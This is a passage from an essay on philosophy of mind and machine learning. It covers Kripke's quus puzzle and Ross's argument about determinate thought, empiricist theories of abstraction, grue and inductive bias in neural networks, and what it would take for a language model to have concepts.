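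Quine's linguist sees only what speakers do and what is around them, but Leftow's materialist can also appeal to the speaker's brain and how it came to work as it does. Ramos-Díaz has an example that seems to help Feser. He imagines taking the wire to a planet where people use quidentity as we use identity and judge the wire an excellent device. Nothing in the wire has changed, so the wire alone doesn't fix its rule. But the people on the two planets differ physically in their habits and training, so the example leaves open whether the wire and its users together fix the rule. Ramos-Díaz would say that purely physical users have the same problem as the wire, so a materialist needs some physical thing that has its own standard.

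Ruth Millikan proposed that evolution can give an organism a definite rule to follow. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. A different rule could match this one in every past chase but differ in other cases. Millikan argues that hoverflies follow the first rule because conforming to it explains how their ancestors caught females. On this account, a fly that turns the wrong way has made an error, even without a designer to define what counts as one. Training might similarly give a neural network a standard, since it keeps weight changes that reduce the loss.

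Feser uses Putnam's example of the dog and the meat substitute against the appeal to natural selection. Evolution made the dog's inner states useful, and they would have been equally useful whether they represented meat or anything that tasted like it. The same objection applies to arithmetic, because if adding helped our ancestors, so would a rule that gave correct sums up to a million and nonsense afterwards. Evolutionary history can explain how something can malfunction without having been designed, but it does not easily distinguish between rules that give the same results in every case that has occurred.

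Brains also pose a problem for Feser. Part of his answer to the logic gates was that computers are artefacts, whose purposes come from outside. But as an Aristotelian, he thinks living things have purposes of their own. A brain may therefore go wrong by its own standard, so the argument about designers does not apply to it. To deny that a brain can follow one definite rule, he has to rely on the dog example and its claim that natural purposes are never specific enough to determine one.

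David Lewis's "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) proposes that when two interpretations fit a thinker's behaviour equally well, we should favour the more *natural* one. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things which share them are really alike. Green things are alike in a way that "grue" things are not, since grue is Nelson Goodman's invented colour that switches from green to blue at some date. Quus similarly matches addition until the numbers get large, then gives different answers. If nothing in a person corresponds to that switch, then on this view the person means plus.

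Lewis's reply deals with the rule that turns to nonsense after a million, and it works for calculators as well as brains. But it depends on an objective ranking of functions. Boghossian says that functions like quus are all perfectly good mathematical functions, and a follower of Ross can add that a physicist would not find "being more natural" in a calculator. Lewis allowed that universals might make some properties natural, or that naturalness might be a basic, unexplained fact. A materialist who uses his reply is therefore committed to real likeness, which a strict nominalist would reject. To rule out the reply, Ross would still need an argument against the ranking itself. More examples like quus would not provide one, because the ranking already excludes such cases, as it does grue.

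### Is human thought determinate?

Quine and Daniel Dennett would accept Ross's premise about matter but reject his other premise. On their view, no fact determines one exact meaning for what people think or say either. Ross calls this view "expensive", and Feser explains why in four objections.

Ross first argues that it is implausible to deny that our thinking has "pure forms", since the denial seems to mean that nobody has ever added. But that is how Ross describes the position. Wein (2013), in *purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to think that logical thought needs these forms. If it doesn't, we can still call what people do at the supermarket "adding". A commenter on Oerter's post asked whether children who have learned their times tables by rote are not multiplying. Ross has to say that they aren't, or not fully, because he excludes routines. Much ordinary arithmetic would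 fail his test, so we can be confident that we add without being confident that we do what he means by adding.

Two more of Feser's objections concern logic. Natural science depends on mathematics and logic, so he thinks it would be strange to deny in the name of science that we ever really do either. He also argues that if nobody ever reasons in a valid form, neither do Quine and Dennett when they argue for their view. Dillard answered that the validity of an argument in a formal language does not depend on facts about human thinking. Feser fairly responded that a valid argument on paper is no use to people whose thoughts never determinately follow it.

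But they would lose little. A rule could agree with *modus ponens* for every argument of fewer than 10⁴⁰ words and allow any conclusion for longer ones. If our reasoning were indeterminate between the two, no inference that anyone ever made would lead from truth to falsehood on that account. Quine's own arguments would be as trustworthy as before, though he would have to give up the claim that his thinking settles what follows from arguments too long for anyone to state. Ross is right that strict validity requires all the cases, but we could give up strictness about cases nobody can reach and still have reasons for our beliefs.

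The remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, comes from Ross and Feser. They argue that we can't deny that we ever think determinately of addition without knowing what we are denying, and that knowing this takes a determinate thought of addition. The sceptic's own example supports them. If the sceptic's word "plus" meant quus, the sentence "plus and quus give different answers for 68 and 57" would be false, since both would give 5. The sceptic therefore needs "plus" to mean plus to state the problem. Boghossian notes that Kripke postpones this difficulty by first asking only what people meant in the past, as though the meaning of their present words were secure, and later extending the doubt to the present.

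Boghossian therefore defends the conditional claim that if only naturalistic facts fix what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. This claim is not self-refuting, because it leaves open whether meaning is indeterminate or depends on facts that naturalism leaves out. Scott Soames, whom Boghossian discusses, rejects the conditional. He grants that nobody could work out what a person means from the physical facts by reasoning alone. But those facts might still determine what the person means, just as facts about H₂O determine that there is water in a glass, even though nobody could have discovered this by analysing the word "water". Soames can thus accept that our thoughts are determinate and remain a naturalist. He still needs to explain which physical facts fix what we mean, and Lewis's account is the most developed of those above.

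Feser holds that meaning plus is a state of its own kind and does not consist in behaviour, images or dispositions. Kripke thought this answer desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite state in a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums. Feser replies that a mystery is better than a contradiction. But his account doesn't obviously require anything immaterial. In answering Dillard, he insists that a dog is material even though it has powers that are not reducible to those of its parts. Determinate thought might be another such power of a living body. Feser rightly says that Ross argues from the determinacy of thought, not from its irreducibility. But the quus argument counts only against dispositions, circuits and similar facts. It gives no independent reason to think that an irreducible power of a material thing must be indeterminate too.

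### What follows for machines

If Ross's argument is sound, no machine grasps the rule of addition, and no finite set of outputs, even a century of correct answers, could be evidence that one does. Examining the machine's internal workings would not provide such evidence either, because Ross applies the argument to every physical process, however complex.

The same outputs would be no better as evidence about people. Oerter imagined a woman called Hilda who can add, and objected that Ross's reasoning about the machine applies equally to her. Feser replied that it would apply only if Hilda were purely physical, which is in dispute, while both sides agree that machines are purely physical. Ross's evidence that people add is that each of us is certain that we do. Dillard objected that this leaves us unable to know what anyone else is thinking, and Feser replied that every theory of mind has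 that problem. So on a view like Ross's, the difference between Hilda and a language model does not show in their behavior.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies quus to language models and concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture what an expression means. This argument doesn't count against machines in particular, because a child's arithmetic lessons are also finite. A trained network also gives outputs for pairs of numbers that never occurred in training, so the question remains whether anything makes those outputs correct.

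Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that a community supplies the standard, so people count you as meaning plus if your answers agree with theirs. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to argue that a machine can match arithmetic without following its rules, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask for your reasons. Feser objects that "agreement" is open to the same doubt as "plus". If the solution works anyway, it does not require an immaterial mind, and whether a machine can follow a rule would depend on how people treat it and how it responds to correction.

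If Quine and Dennett are right, it is indeterminate which rule a person or a machine follows, so indeterminacy is no reason to deny a machine a concept that we allow to people. Researchers could still ask how closely a model's use of "plus" matches ours and where it differs.

If some broader set of physical facts does determine which rule a machine follows, then a machine can follow a definite rule, and whether a given machine does so is an empirical question. A thousand correct sums would support the hypothesis that a network adds without ruling out every rival hypothesis, much as a thousand observations support a law of nature. A mechanism inside the network that treated numbers above some size differently would count against the hypothesis, even if nobody had yet tested a number that large.

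## Can a general concept be learned from particular examples?

Any finite list of sums fits addition but also infinitely many other rules. Learning a category from examples poses the same problem, because the chairs a child has seen do not by themselves determine what else is a chair. Empiricist philosophers have nevertheless held that people get their general ideas from experience of particular things. They usually attributed this to abstraction but disagreed about how it could work.

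### Locke's triangle

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke usually describes abstraction as subtraction. Someone who knows Bucephalus and several other horses forms the general idea of a horse by dropping whatever is peculiar to each one and keeping what they have in common. Dropping still more gives the general idea of an animal.

Late in the book, Locke describes the general idea of a triangle differently. It must be "neither equilateral, equicrural [isosceles], nor scalenon, but all and none of these at once". He concedes that such a thing "cannot exist". Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, finds it unclear why Locke put it this way, since neither being equilateral nor being scalene is a feature that equilateral and scalene triangles share.

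In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), Berkeley invited readers to look in their own minds for an idea that fitted Locke's description. He also asked, mockingly, whether two children really cannot chatter about their sugar-plums until they have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". Berkeley thought that we can only sense or imagine ideas, and that whatever we imagine is specific. This principle also counts against subtraction, because an imagined man is tall, short or middling, and nobody can picture one with no particular height.

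Berkeley proposed that one particular idea can stand for all the others of its sort. A geometer who shows how to bisect a line draws a black line an inch long, and it represents every line. We may prove that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles while looking at an isosceles right-angled triangle. The result holds for other triangles because the proof does not depend on the right angle or the equal sides.

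In a passage he added to a later edition, Berkeley allows that we can consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to its particular angles and sides. This concedes most of what Locke needed. If we can attend to a figure's triangularity and ignore the rest, we can already do what abstraction was supposed to explain, and Berkeley doesn't say how we do it.

### Hume's habit and Kant's rule

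David Hume agreed with Berkeley and added his own argument. He argued that we cannot separate in thought things that do not differ, and that a line's length does not differ from its precise length. He concluded that every idea of a line includes some precise length.

Hume then tried to explain how such a precise idea could be general. When we hear the word "triangle", one image comes to mind, perhaps of an equilateral triangle, and we are ready, by habit, to recall others when we need them. If we start to conclude from the first image that all triangles have three equal angles, images of scalene and isosceles triangles "crowd in upon us", and we notice the mistake. Until then, Hume says, those images were present "only in power".

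Mattey explains that the same image can serve several words on Hume's account. An equilateral triangle may come to mind when we hear "figure", "triangle" or "regular figure", but each word has its own habit and so brings up different counterexamples. The generality is in the habit, not the image, which puts Hume close to the view that concepts are abilities. In *Hume and cognitive science*, Collier (2005) argues that the account is plausible and that some cognitive scientists defend a version of it.

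A habit of recalling figures would mislead us if it brought up the wrong ones, or too few. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner gives the example of Euclid's geometry. For centuries everyone took it to be necessarily true, and nobody could have recalled a counterexample until Riemann conceived of a consistent arrangement that violated it. Hume admitted that he could not explain how the mind selects the right ideas, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

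Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), agreed that no image could be adequate to the concept of a triangle in general. He proposed that a rule for constructing images, which he called a *schema*, connects the concept with them. For triangles, the rule might be to join three points that do not lie on one line. Following it can produce an equilateral triangle or a scalene one. The rule leaves the side lengths unspecified, but it isn't contradictory, because it doesn't call for a triangle without definite side lengths.

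Such a rule is much harder to write for dogs or chairs, and Kant called the use of schemata "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul". His answer also doesn't explain how people could learn every general idea from examples. The rule for triangles already uses the ideas of *three* and *not*, and Kant counted plurality and negation among the basic concepts that the understanding brings to experience.

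### Geach against abstraction

In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach used "abstractionism" to mean the theory that people acquire a concept by attending to one feature of their experience and ignoring the others. He held that nobody acquires any concept this way. A common objection is that the theory seems circular, since we could hardly pick out the feature that several things share without already having the concept of it.

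Laurence and Margolis (2012) illustrate this problem with snowballs in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*. Suppose a child is to acquire the idea of white by looking at several snowballs. If the child already represents each one as white, cold and round, the process starts with the idea it was meant to produce. If the child represents them only as *this* and *that*, the child has no basis for grouping them together. The child might instead start from tropes, the particular whiteness of each snowball, and notice that these are alike. But any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, so the child would have to notice that they are alike in whiteness, which again requires the idea of white.

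Laurence and Margolis conclude that some general representations are very probably innate, though they offer this as the best explanation, not a proof. They also allow that these representations need not be concepts. An eye or a camera can respond the same way to similar light from many different objects. A child could start with responses to many fine shades and learn to group some of them as white. The theory that we learn general concepts by selecting a feature that examples share is circular only if selecting the feature requires judging that it is there.

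Geach's examples from logic are harder for abstractionists to explain. Red things look alike, but things that are not red have no look in common, so nobody could acquire the concept "not" by attending to a shared look. Some abstractionists traced logical words to characteristic feelings, such as hesitation for "or". But people can hesitate without thinking of two alternatives, and they can state alternatives without hesitating.

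Numbers raise a similar problem. *The Fourth Way* recounts Frege's earlier argument that abstraction does not yield the notion of a multitude. If we ignore everything that distinguishes a white cat from a black one, we keep the concept of a cat but lose what made them two. Geach added that children learn to recite the numerals before they count objects, the opposite of what an abstractionist should expect.

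He even denied that abstraction could explain simple colour concepts. A red tile has no feature of being coloured separate from its redness, so attending to its colour would not determine whether someone acquired *red* or *coloured*. This argument is much like Hume's point about length, but it is strongest against learning from a single tile. A learner with many tiles could group red and blue ones together, contrast them with grey ones, and so learn *coloured* without finding an extra feature in any tile.

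### Grue and inductive bias

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) uses the concept "grue" to illustrate a problem that more examples cannot solve. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if we expect the next emeralds to be grue, we should expect those first examined after the date to be blue.

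It is tempting to reject grue because its definition mentions a date. But Goodman also defined *bleen*, which exchanges green and blue in the definition. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Which words need a date depends on which words we start with. (Quus is the same kind of problem in arithmetic.)

Even labelled examples fit more than one concept. Suppose that in the training photographs every chair stands on a floor and every dog stands on grass. The labels "chair" and "dog" then fit the backgrounds as well as they fit the furniture and the animals. A photograph of a dog on a carpet, labelled "dog", would rule out the background interpretation, but others would remain.

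Any learner that generalises must favour some categories over others that fit its examples equally well. Machine learning researchers call the source of this preference an *inductive bias*. In a neural network, that source can be the arrangement of the layers, the starting weights or the training procedure.

In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models were trained only on text where subjects stood next to their verbs. In such text, a verb could be agreeing with its subject or merely with the nearest noun. The two rules give different results for "The keys to the cabinet are", where the noun nearest the verb is singular. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them. Because the training examples of agreement fit both rules, the preference must have come from the models' design, their training procedure or other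 patterns in the text.

### What unlabelled pictures cannot reveal

When people label examples for a network, they help it with a concept they already have. Many researchers hoped that a network could instead discover, from unlabelled pictures, the separate factors that produced them, with one number for an object's size, another for its tilt, and so on. They called this a *disentangled* representation. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can guarantee such a representation without prior assumptions about the data or the model.

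We can see the idea of the proof with pictures of triangles that vary only in size and tilt. Let *s* be a triangle's size and *t* its tilt, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that the two are independent and that each follows a bell curve. Now define two new numbers:

*u* = (*s* + *t*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *t*)/√2

A triangle with *s* = 1 and *t* = 1 has *u* ≈ 1.41 and *v* = 0. If we plot *s* against *t* for all the pictures, the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Changing to *u* and *v* only turns the axes (and flips one of them), so the cloud looks the same. Therefore *u* and *v* are also independent, with the same bell curves as *s* and *t*. We can also work out *s* and *t* from *u* and *v* and redraw every picture.

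Suppose one machine draws triangles using size and tilt, and another uses *u* and *v*, where raising *u* alone makes a triangle both bigger and more tilted. Both machines would produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, so no number of pictures could show which pair of factors a machine should use.

Turning the axes by other angles gives infinitely many more pairs. The proof also covers factors that don't follow a bell curve. Locatello and colleagues can stretch or squeeze each factor until it does, turn the axes, and then undo the stretching. The result holds for two or more independent factors that vary continuously. As with grue, which factors seem odd depends on which pair we start with, because size is itself a mixture of *u* and *v*.

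They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

The theorem applies to separate pictures from one fixed source. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of pictures can replace labels if only some of the factors change within each pair. Successive frames of a film are often like this, as are a child's views of a toy while someone turns it over. A learner still has to assume that few things change at once, but that assumption is about change in general, not about triangles or toys.

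### Buckner on how layers abstract

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that researchers did all the abstraction for their AI programs, none of which could find an arbitrary chair in an arbitrary photograph. Buckner argues that *deep convolutional neural networks*, which became the standard design for recognising images, do some of this abstraction themselves. He also thinks they solve two old problems for empiricists. Locke did not explain how one general idea could cover examples with incompatible properties, and Hume did not explain how the mind gets from a general idea back to suitable examples.

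Recognising chairs is difficult because a chair seen from the front may look more like some other object than like the same chair seen from behind. Engineers use the term *nuisance variation* for differences, such as position, size and angle, that don't affect what kind of thing an object is. If we treat each picture as a point in a space, nuisance variation mixes up the points for different kinds. Buckner borrows a comparison with sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network partly unfolds the sheets, until the chairs lie near one another and apart from everything else.

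Hubel and Wiesel found in 1962 that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one position and angle, while others respond to similar edges over a wider area. In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network that imitated this arrangement. Some of its units detected a feature, and others pooled the results from nearby detectors.

Suppose a network has to recognise the pattern dark-light-dark in a strip of seven pixels, each dark (1) or light (0). Its detector multiplies three neighbouring pixels by 1, −1 and 1, adds the results, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative total with 0. This gives 1 for dark-light-dark and 0 for the other seven arrangements of three pixels. The network applies the detector at all five positions where it fits, and a pooling unit passes on the largest result.

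| Strip | Pixels | Detector results | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pattern on the left | 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| B: pattern further right | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| C: two dark pixels together | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

Strip A differs from strip C in two pixels and from strip B in four, so comparing pixels would group A with C. After pooling, A and B have the same value and C has a different one. A real network learns thousands of detectors, pools over small areas and repeats the process through many layers. Later detectors can then respond to combinations such as corners and whole figures.

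The detector uses the same three weights at every position, so a network that learned them from strips like A would immediately recognise the pattern in B. A network with separate weights for each position could fit the same training strips, but those strips would not set its weights for the right-hand side. The inductive bias here is the designers' built-in assumption that a feature's position doesn't affect what kind of thing it belongs to. This is usually true of chairs but not of digits, since 17 and 71 are different numbers.

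Buckner answers Locke's problem by suggesting that the general idea of a triangle could be a whole region of the transformed space. The region contains points for equilateral and scalene triangles but is neither kind of triangle. It is not an image, so Berkeley's failure to find it in his own mind is weak evidence against it.

To solve Hume's problem, a network would have to reverse the process and produce examples from the region. It cannot simply run backwards, because pooling discards information such as where the pattern was. Engineers work around this by adding assumptions about what pictures are usually like or training further layers to fill in the details. By 2015 a network could generate images of chairs from many angles and of new designs partway between two known ones. Buckner compares this to Kant's rules for constructing instances, except that nobody has to state a rule.

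He discusses the categories that an individual uses, and leaves aside concepts in Frege's sense, which different people share and which have objective standards of correctness. So his argument mainly concerns how a machine could learn a general state.

His book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* extends the argument beyond perception. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, he claims that suitable networks can explain many human and animal faculties and conform rather closely to what earlier empiricists proposed. New Books Network's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* places him between those who think the mind starts as a blank slate and those who think it has innate faculties for particular subjects. He accepts built-in structure if it is general enough to help with many kinds of thing.

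### "Not", "or" and number again

The pooling unit in the example outputs 1 if the pattern is in the first position *or* the second *or* any other. A neuron that subtracted this value from 1 would output 1 exactly when the pattern was *not* there. Networks can therefore compute with "or" and "not", but the designers of this one built in the "or" when they added a pooling unit. The network did not learn it by finding a visual feature that alternatives share. Each operation also applies to only one pattern, whereas someone who has the concept *not* can deny anything they can assert.

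Pooling handles number less well. The strip 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 contains the pattern twice, with the middle dark pixel belonging to both, but pooling still gives 1. A unit that added up the detector results would give 2, but it would count only occurrences of this one pattern and so would not represent what two cats have in common with two knocks on a door.

Buckner accepts part of this objection. He points out that a set has the same number of members in whatever order we count them, and that a valid form of argument stays valid however we swap the things it is about. Number and validity therefore fit his definition of abstraction, on which a representation is more abstract if it tolerates more of the variation that a task requires it to ignore. But he doubts that detecting and pooling could cover every rearrangement. A network might need extra components, such as ways to state hypotheses explicitly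 or to represent "all". This is a large exception, because Geach included "every" among the concepts that abstraction cannot supply.

Buckner has evidence that the method works beyond the senses. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received board positions as symbols rather than pictures. Even without searching through future moves, its networks won 85 per cent of their games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated over 100,000 games per turn. But Go patterns still have a spatial layout, unlike the concepts "not" and "every".

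Language models learn these words differently, from billions of sentences in which people use "not" to deny things and "or" to leave alternatives open, rather than from things that look alike. Geach held that a concept is an ability that people exercise in judgments and express in the intelligent use of words. His objection therefore shows that attending to a common feature is the wrong way to learn "not", but leaves open whether it can be learned from examples in some other way.

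### Shape, texture and noise

Buckner's account predicts that a trained network will ignore differences that don't affect what kind of thing an object is. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figure was about 22 per cent.

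The finding by Geirhos and colleagues is awkward for Buckner, who had presented artistic style as one more nuisance that networks learn to adjust for. Geirhos and colleagues made their pictures with the same style-transfer technique and found that the network mostly classified them by style. The network had been relying on texture, a surface cue that worked in ordinary photographs because things with the texture of elephant skin are usually elephants.

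Buckner can reply with another result from the same experiment. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained the network on images with randomly altered textures, it chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. The layers could learn to ignore texture once it stopped predicting the label. So the reliance on texture came largely from the training pictures, as expected if a network learns to ignore only what varies within a category.

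Burgert and colleagues, in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* (2025), object that the mixed pictures used to measure the bias force a choice between two cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. If they are right, the networks do not prefer texture, but a network that relies on local shape might still mistake three corners scattered over a page for a triangle.

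Noise causes a different kind of error. A slight, carefully chosen change to an image may lead a network to confidently put it in another category, while people see no difference. Buckner replies that such images don't occur naturally, and that people might be vulnerable to some of them too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a less reassuring explanation, that these changes exploit real regularities people don't notice. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, gave each picture the mistaken label and trained a new network on the results. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary pictures fairly well, so it must have learned such regularities. Unlike grue, which fits only the examples already seen, these regularities also helped predict new cases.

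### How many examples?

The most commonly used version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures, while a child can learn a new kind of object from very few examples. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner replies that this comparison undercounts the child's experience. A child who walks around a single chair sees it from hundreds of angles and may replay the experience in memory. He points out in the 2018 paper that transformations learned for one category help with others, so a network that can already recognise chairs should learn tables more quickly.

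Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake partly tested this in 2024. They trained networks on 200 hours of video from a camera that one child wore over two years, without labels or built-in assumptions about particular subjects. On average, their best networks for recognition performed about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. A child's visual experience thus contains enough to learn many broad categories, although children do much better with it than these networks did.

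Built-in assumptions can reduce the number of examples that a network needs. In 2020, researchers at Google applied the transformer, the usual design for language models, to images. It lacks the kind of pooling layers that Buckner describes and has far fewer built-in assumptions about position. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but better when trained on 14 million to 300 million pictures. A network can therefore bring varied examples of a kind together without detecting and pooling.

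Large networks can also get every training example right without finding anything general. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite experiments in which networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of items, so there was no principle to find. The convolutional design doesn't prevent this, so its bias makes abstraction easier but doesn't ensure it.

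Language models need even more data than image networks. Millière and Buckner note that these models process orders of magnitude more words than any child hears, so their success does not refute the argument that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. According to that argument, the evidence available to a child fits many grammars and the correct one is not obviously the simplest, yet children reliably learn it without trying the others. Researchers now train small models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. They can remove particular constructions from the text and check whether a model still learns the rule from indirect evidence.

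## What must a system be able to do to have a concept?

A thermostat sorts temperatures into those below its setting and the rest, but few people would say it has the concept of cold. Pigeons are a harder case. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck when a photograph had a person in it, using more than 1,200 slides in which the people varied in age, dress and distance and were sometimes partly hidden. The birds learned to do this well, but the task only required them to peck at the right slides, which a pigeon could do without being able to use the category in any other way.

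Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, therefore test for more than sorting. They may test whether an animal can classify something it cannot see. In 1980, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tried this with three chimpanzees, Sherman, Austin and Lana, who had learned to use geometric symbols as names for things. All three learned to label three edible items "food" and three inedible ones "tool". The researchers then showed them only the symbols for other objects, so the chimpanzees couldn't rely on whether something looked edible. The trials were blind, to prevent accidental hints, and only the first response to each name counted, so learning during the test couldn't improve the scores. Sherman and Austin classified many names correctly, but Lana failed.

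The six training items alone would not have revealed this difference. Even so, Sherman and Austin may not have had the concept of food that people have. A name might have reminded them of eating, and that might have been enough to prompt "food".

The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) proposes testing AI systems with methods devised for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. According to the abstract, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. A test that is informative about chimpanzees may therefore be less informative about a machine, because a model may have one ability without the others that accompany it in apes. To choose tests for machines, we need to know what having a concept requires, and philosophers have proposed several standards.

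### Keeping track of things

Fred Dretske held that a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that a fly is present only if, given certain background conditions, the state makes it certain that one is. This approach is attractive because it connects thought to the world without needing an interpreter.

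But it has trouble explaining mistakes. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees occasionally do. If the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Dretske considered only what the state carried information about while the animal was learning. Ruth Millikan considered what natural selection favoured the state for, as with her hoverflies. Jerry Fodor proposed that some causes depend on others. A mule painted with stripes may make me think "zebra", but only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still make me think it if painted mules didn't.

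All three solutions allow for error but require little else. The factory sorter from earlier tracks triangular tiles and can make mistakes about them. Tracking is better understood as a condition for representing anything at all, which leaves open what else a concept requires.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet this condition and several stricter ones. The conditions are that a model's activations carry information about the world, affect its output, support ordinary patterns of reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent, and that a process of selection produced them. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers read or altered activations. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as selection because, like evolution, it sets a goal and so a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing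 it. They do so even though evolution works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

They concede that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them more fully. They also find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. So their argument supports the claim that models have general states, but having a concept may require more.

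Patrick Butlin also starts from functions in "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2023), but he is less generous. He argues that what a system's states represent depends on what the system is for. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had the function of continuing text, so it needed to represent words but not the things they stand for. It answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly without being given any examples. But if it could output the statement that Richard I was king before John, it might have represented only that such statements are common. Butlin prefers this explanation partly because such a model can be expected to repeat popular misconceptions. People may use the model to find out about kings, but on his view a use that didn't help shape the model doesn't affect what its states represent.

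Butlin contrasts this with a chatbot built to advise patients. Its success depends on whether the user really has shingles, so representing rashes and skin, as well as the words "rash" and "skin", would help it.

Butlin's contrast is less sharp now than when he drew it. His reasoning suggests that if post-training rewards a chatbot for correct answers, some of its states could acquire functions concerning the world. Goldstein and Levinstein also question his assumption that prediction is purely linguistic, because representing the world may be a way to predict what people write about it. A state could then have the function of tracking rashes in order to predict the next word correctly.

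### Combining thoughts, and thinking of absent things

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a condition that the tile sorter clearly fails. According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think "this triangle is red" and "that square is large" can also think "this triangle is large" and "that square is red." If someone could think of redness only in connection with this one triangle, their thought "this triangle is red" would be a single, unstructured response, and we would have no reason to credit them with a separate concept of red.

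The constraint concerns which thoughts a system can have, not how it stores them. A neural network could satisfy it by building each representation from reusable parts, as a sentence is built from words, but it wouldn't have to. Researchers can test for this ability by controlling what a model learns from. They might train it on text in which a certain word is only the subject of a sentence, then see whether it can handle that word as an object. Millière and Buckner report that ordinary transformers do very well at this kind of recombination, but that their ability to build unfamiliar sentence structures is still disputed.

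Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, argues that a thinker must be able to combine representations in new ways without a matching stimulus. Suppose an animal has seen green fruit and blue bugs, but can represent a fruit as blue only when a blue fruit is in front of it. In a sense it meets Evans's constraint, because the right stimulus would produce each combination. But such an animal, which Camp calls a "passive reactor", can't wonder whether there is any blue fruit across the river.

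A language model computes nothing until it receives an input, but that doesn't rule it out, because people's thoughts have triggers too. A model that reads about rashes is already dealing with them when none is present. Since a text model's stimuli are words, a fairer test is whether it can introduce a concept that nobody has mentioned. Butlin's medical chatbot might do this if a user reported a rash and it hypothesized that the user had shingles. However, it could produce the word "shingles" merely because that word often appears near "rash". The evidence would be better if the hypothesis guided the chatbot's next question and the chatbot dropped the hypothesis when the answer was evidence against it.

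Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, denies that abilities like these are part of what it is to have a concept. Following Fodor, he takes concepts to be mental symbols and holds that people can reason because their minds operate on these symbols. Having the symbols explains the ability to reason, so it can't consist in that ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that concepts are mental representations is the default in cognitive science. Its supporters argue that it explains, for example, how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

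Quilty-Dunn imagines someone with a very small working memory who has the concept *horse that is smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth*. Whenever this person tries to apply it to a particular horse, they run out of memory before completing the thought. Quilty-Dunn says the person still has the concept even though they can't combine it with others, and that a chip that added memory would make the combinations possible at once. Camp already allows that a trauma or a strange chemical reaction might block someone's use of a concept without removing it, and Quilty-Dunn sees no reason to treat an inborn limit differently. He concludes that having a concept is just storing a symbol, even if its owner can never retrieve it.

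That conclusion is hard to accept, because a symbol that nothing in a creature can retrieve plays no part in its thinking. The memory example is more convincing, and it matters for how we test machines. Quilty-Dunn agrees that abilities are excellent evidence of concepts, so a success is much the same evidence on his view as on Camp's. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may have the concept but lack the means to use it. Researchers can give a language model something like his chip by letting it write out intermediate steps, which gives it somewhere to keep partial results, and then see whether the failure goes away.

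### Giving reasons and being wrong

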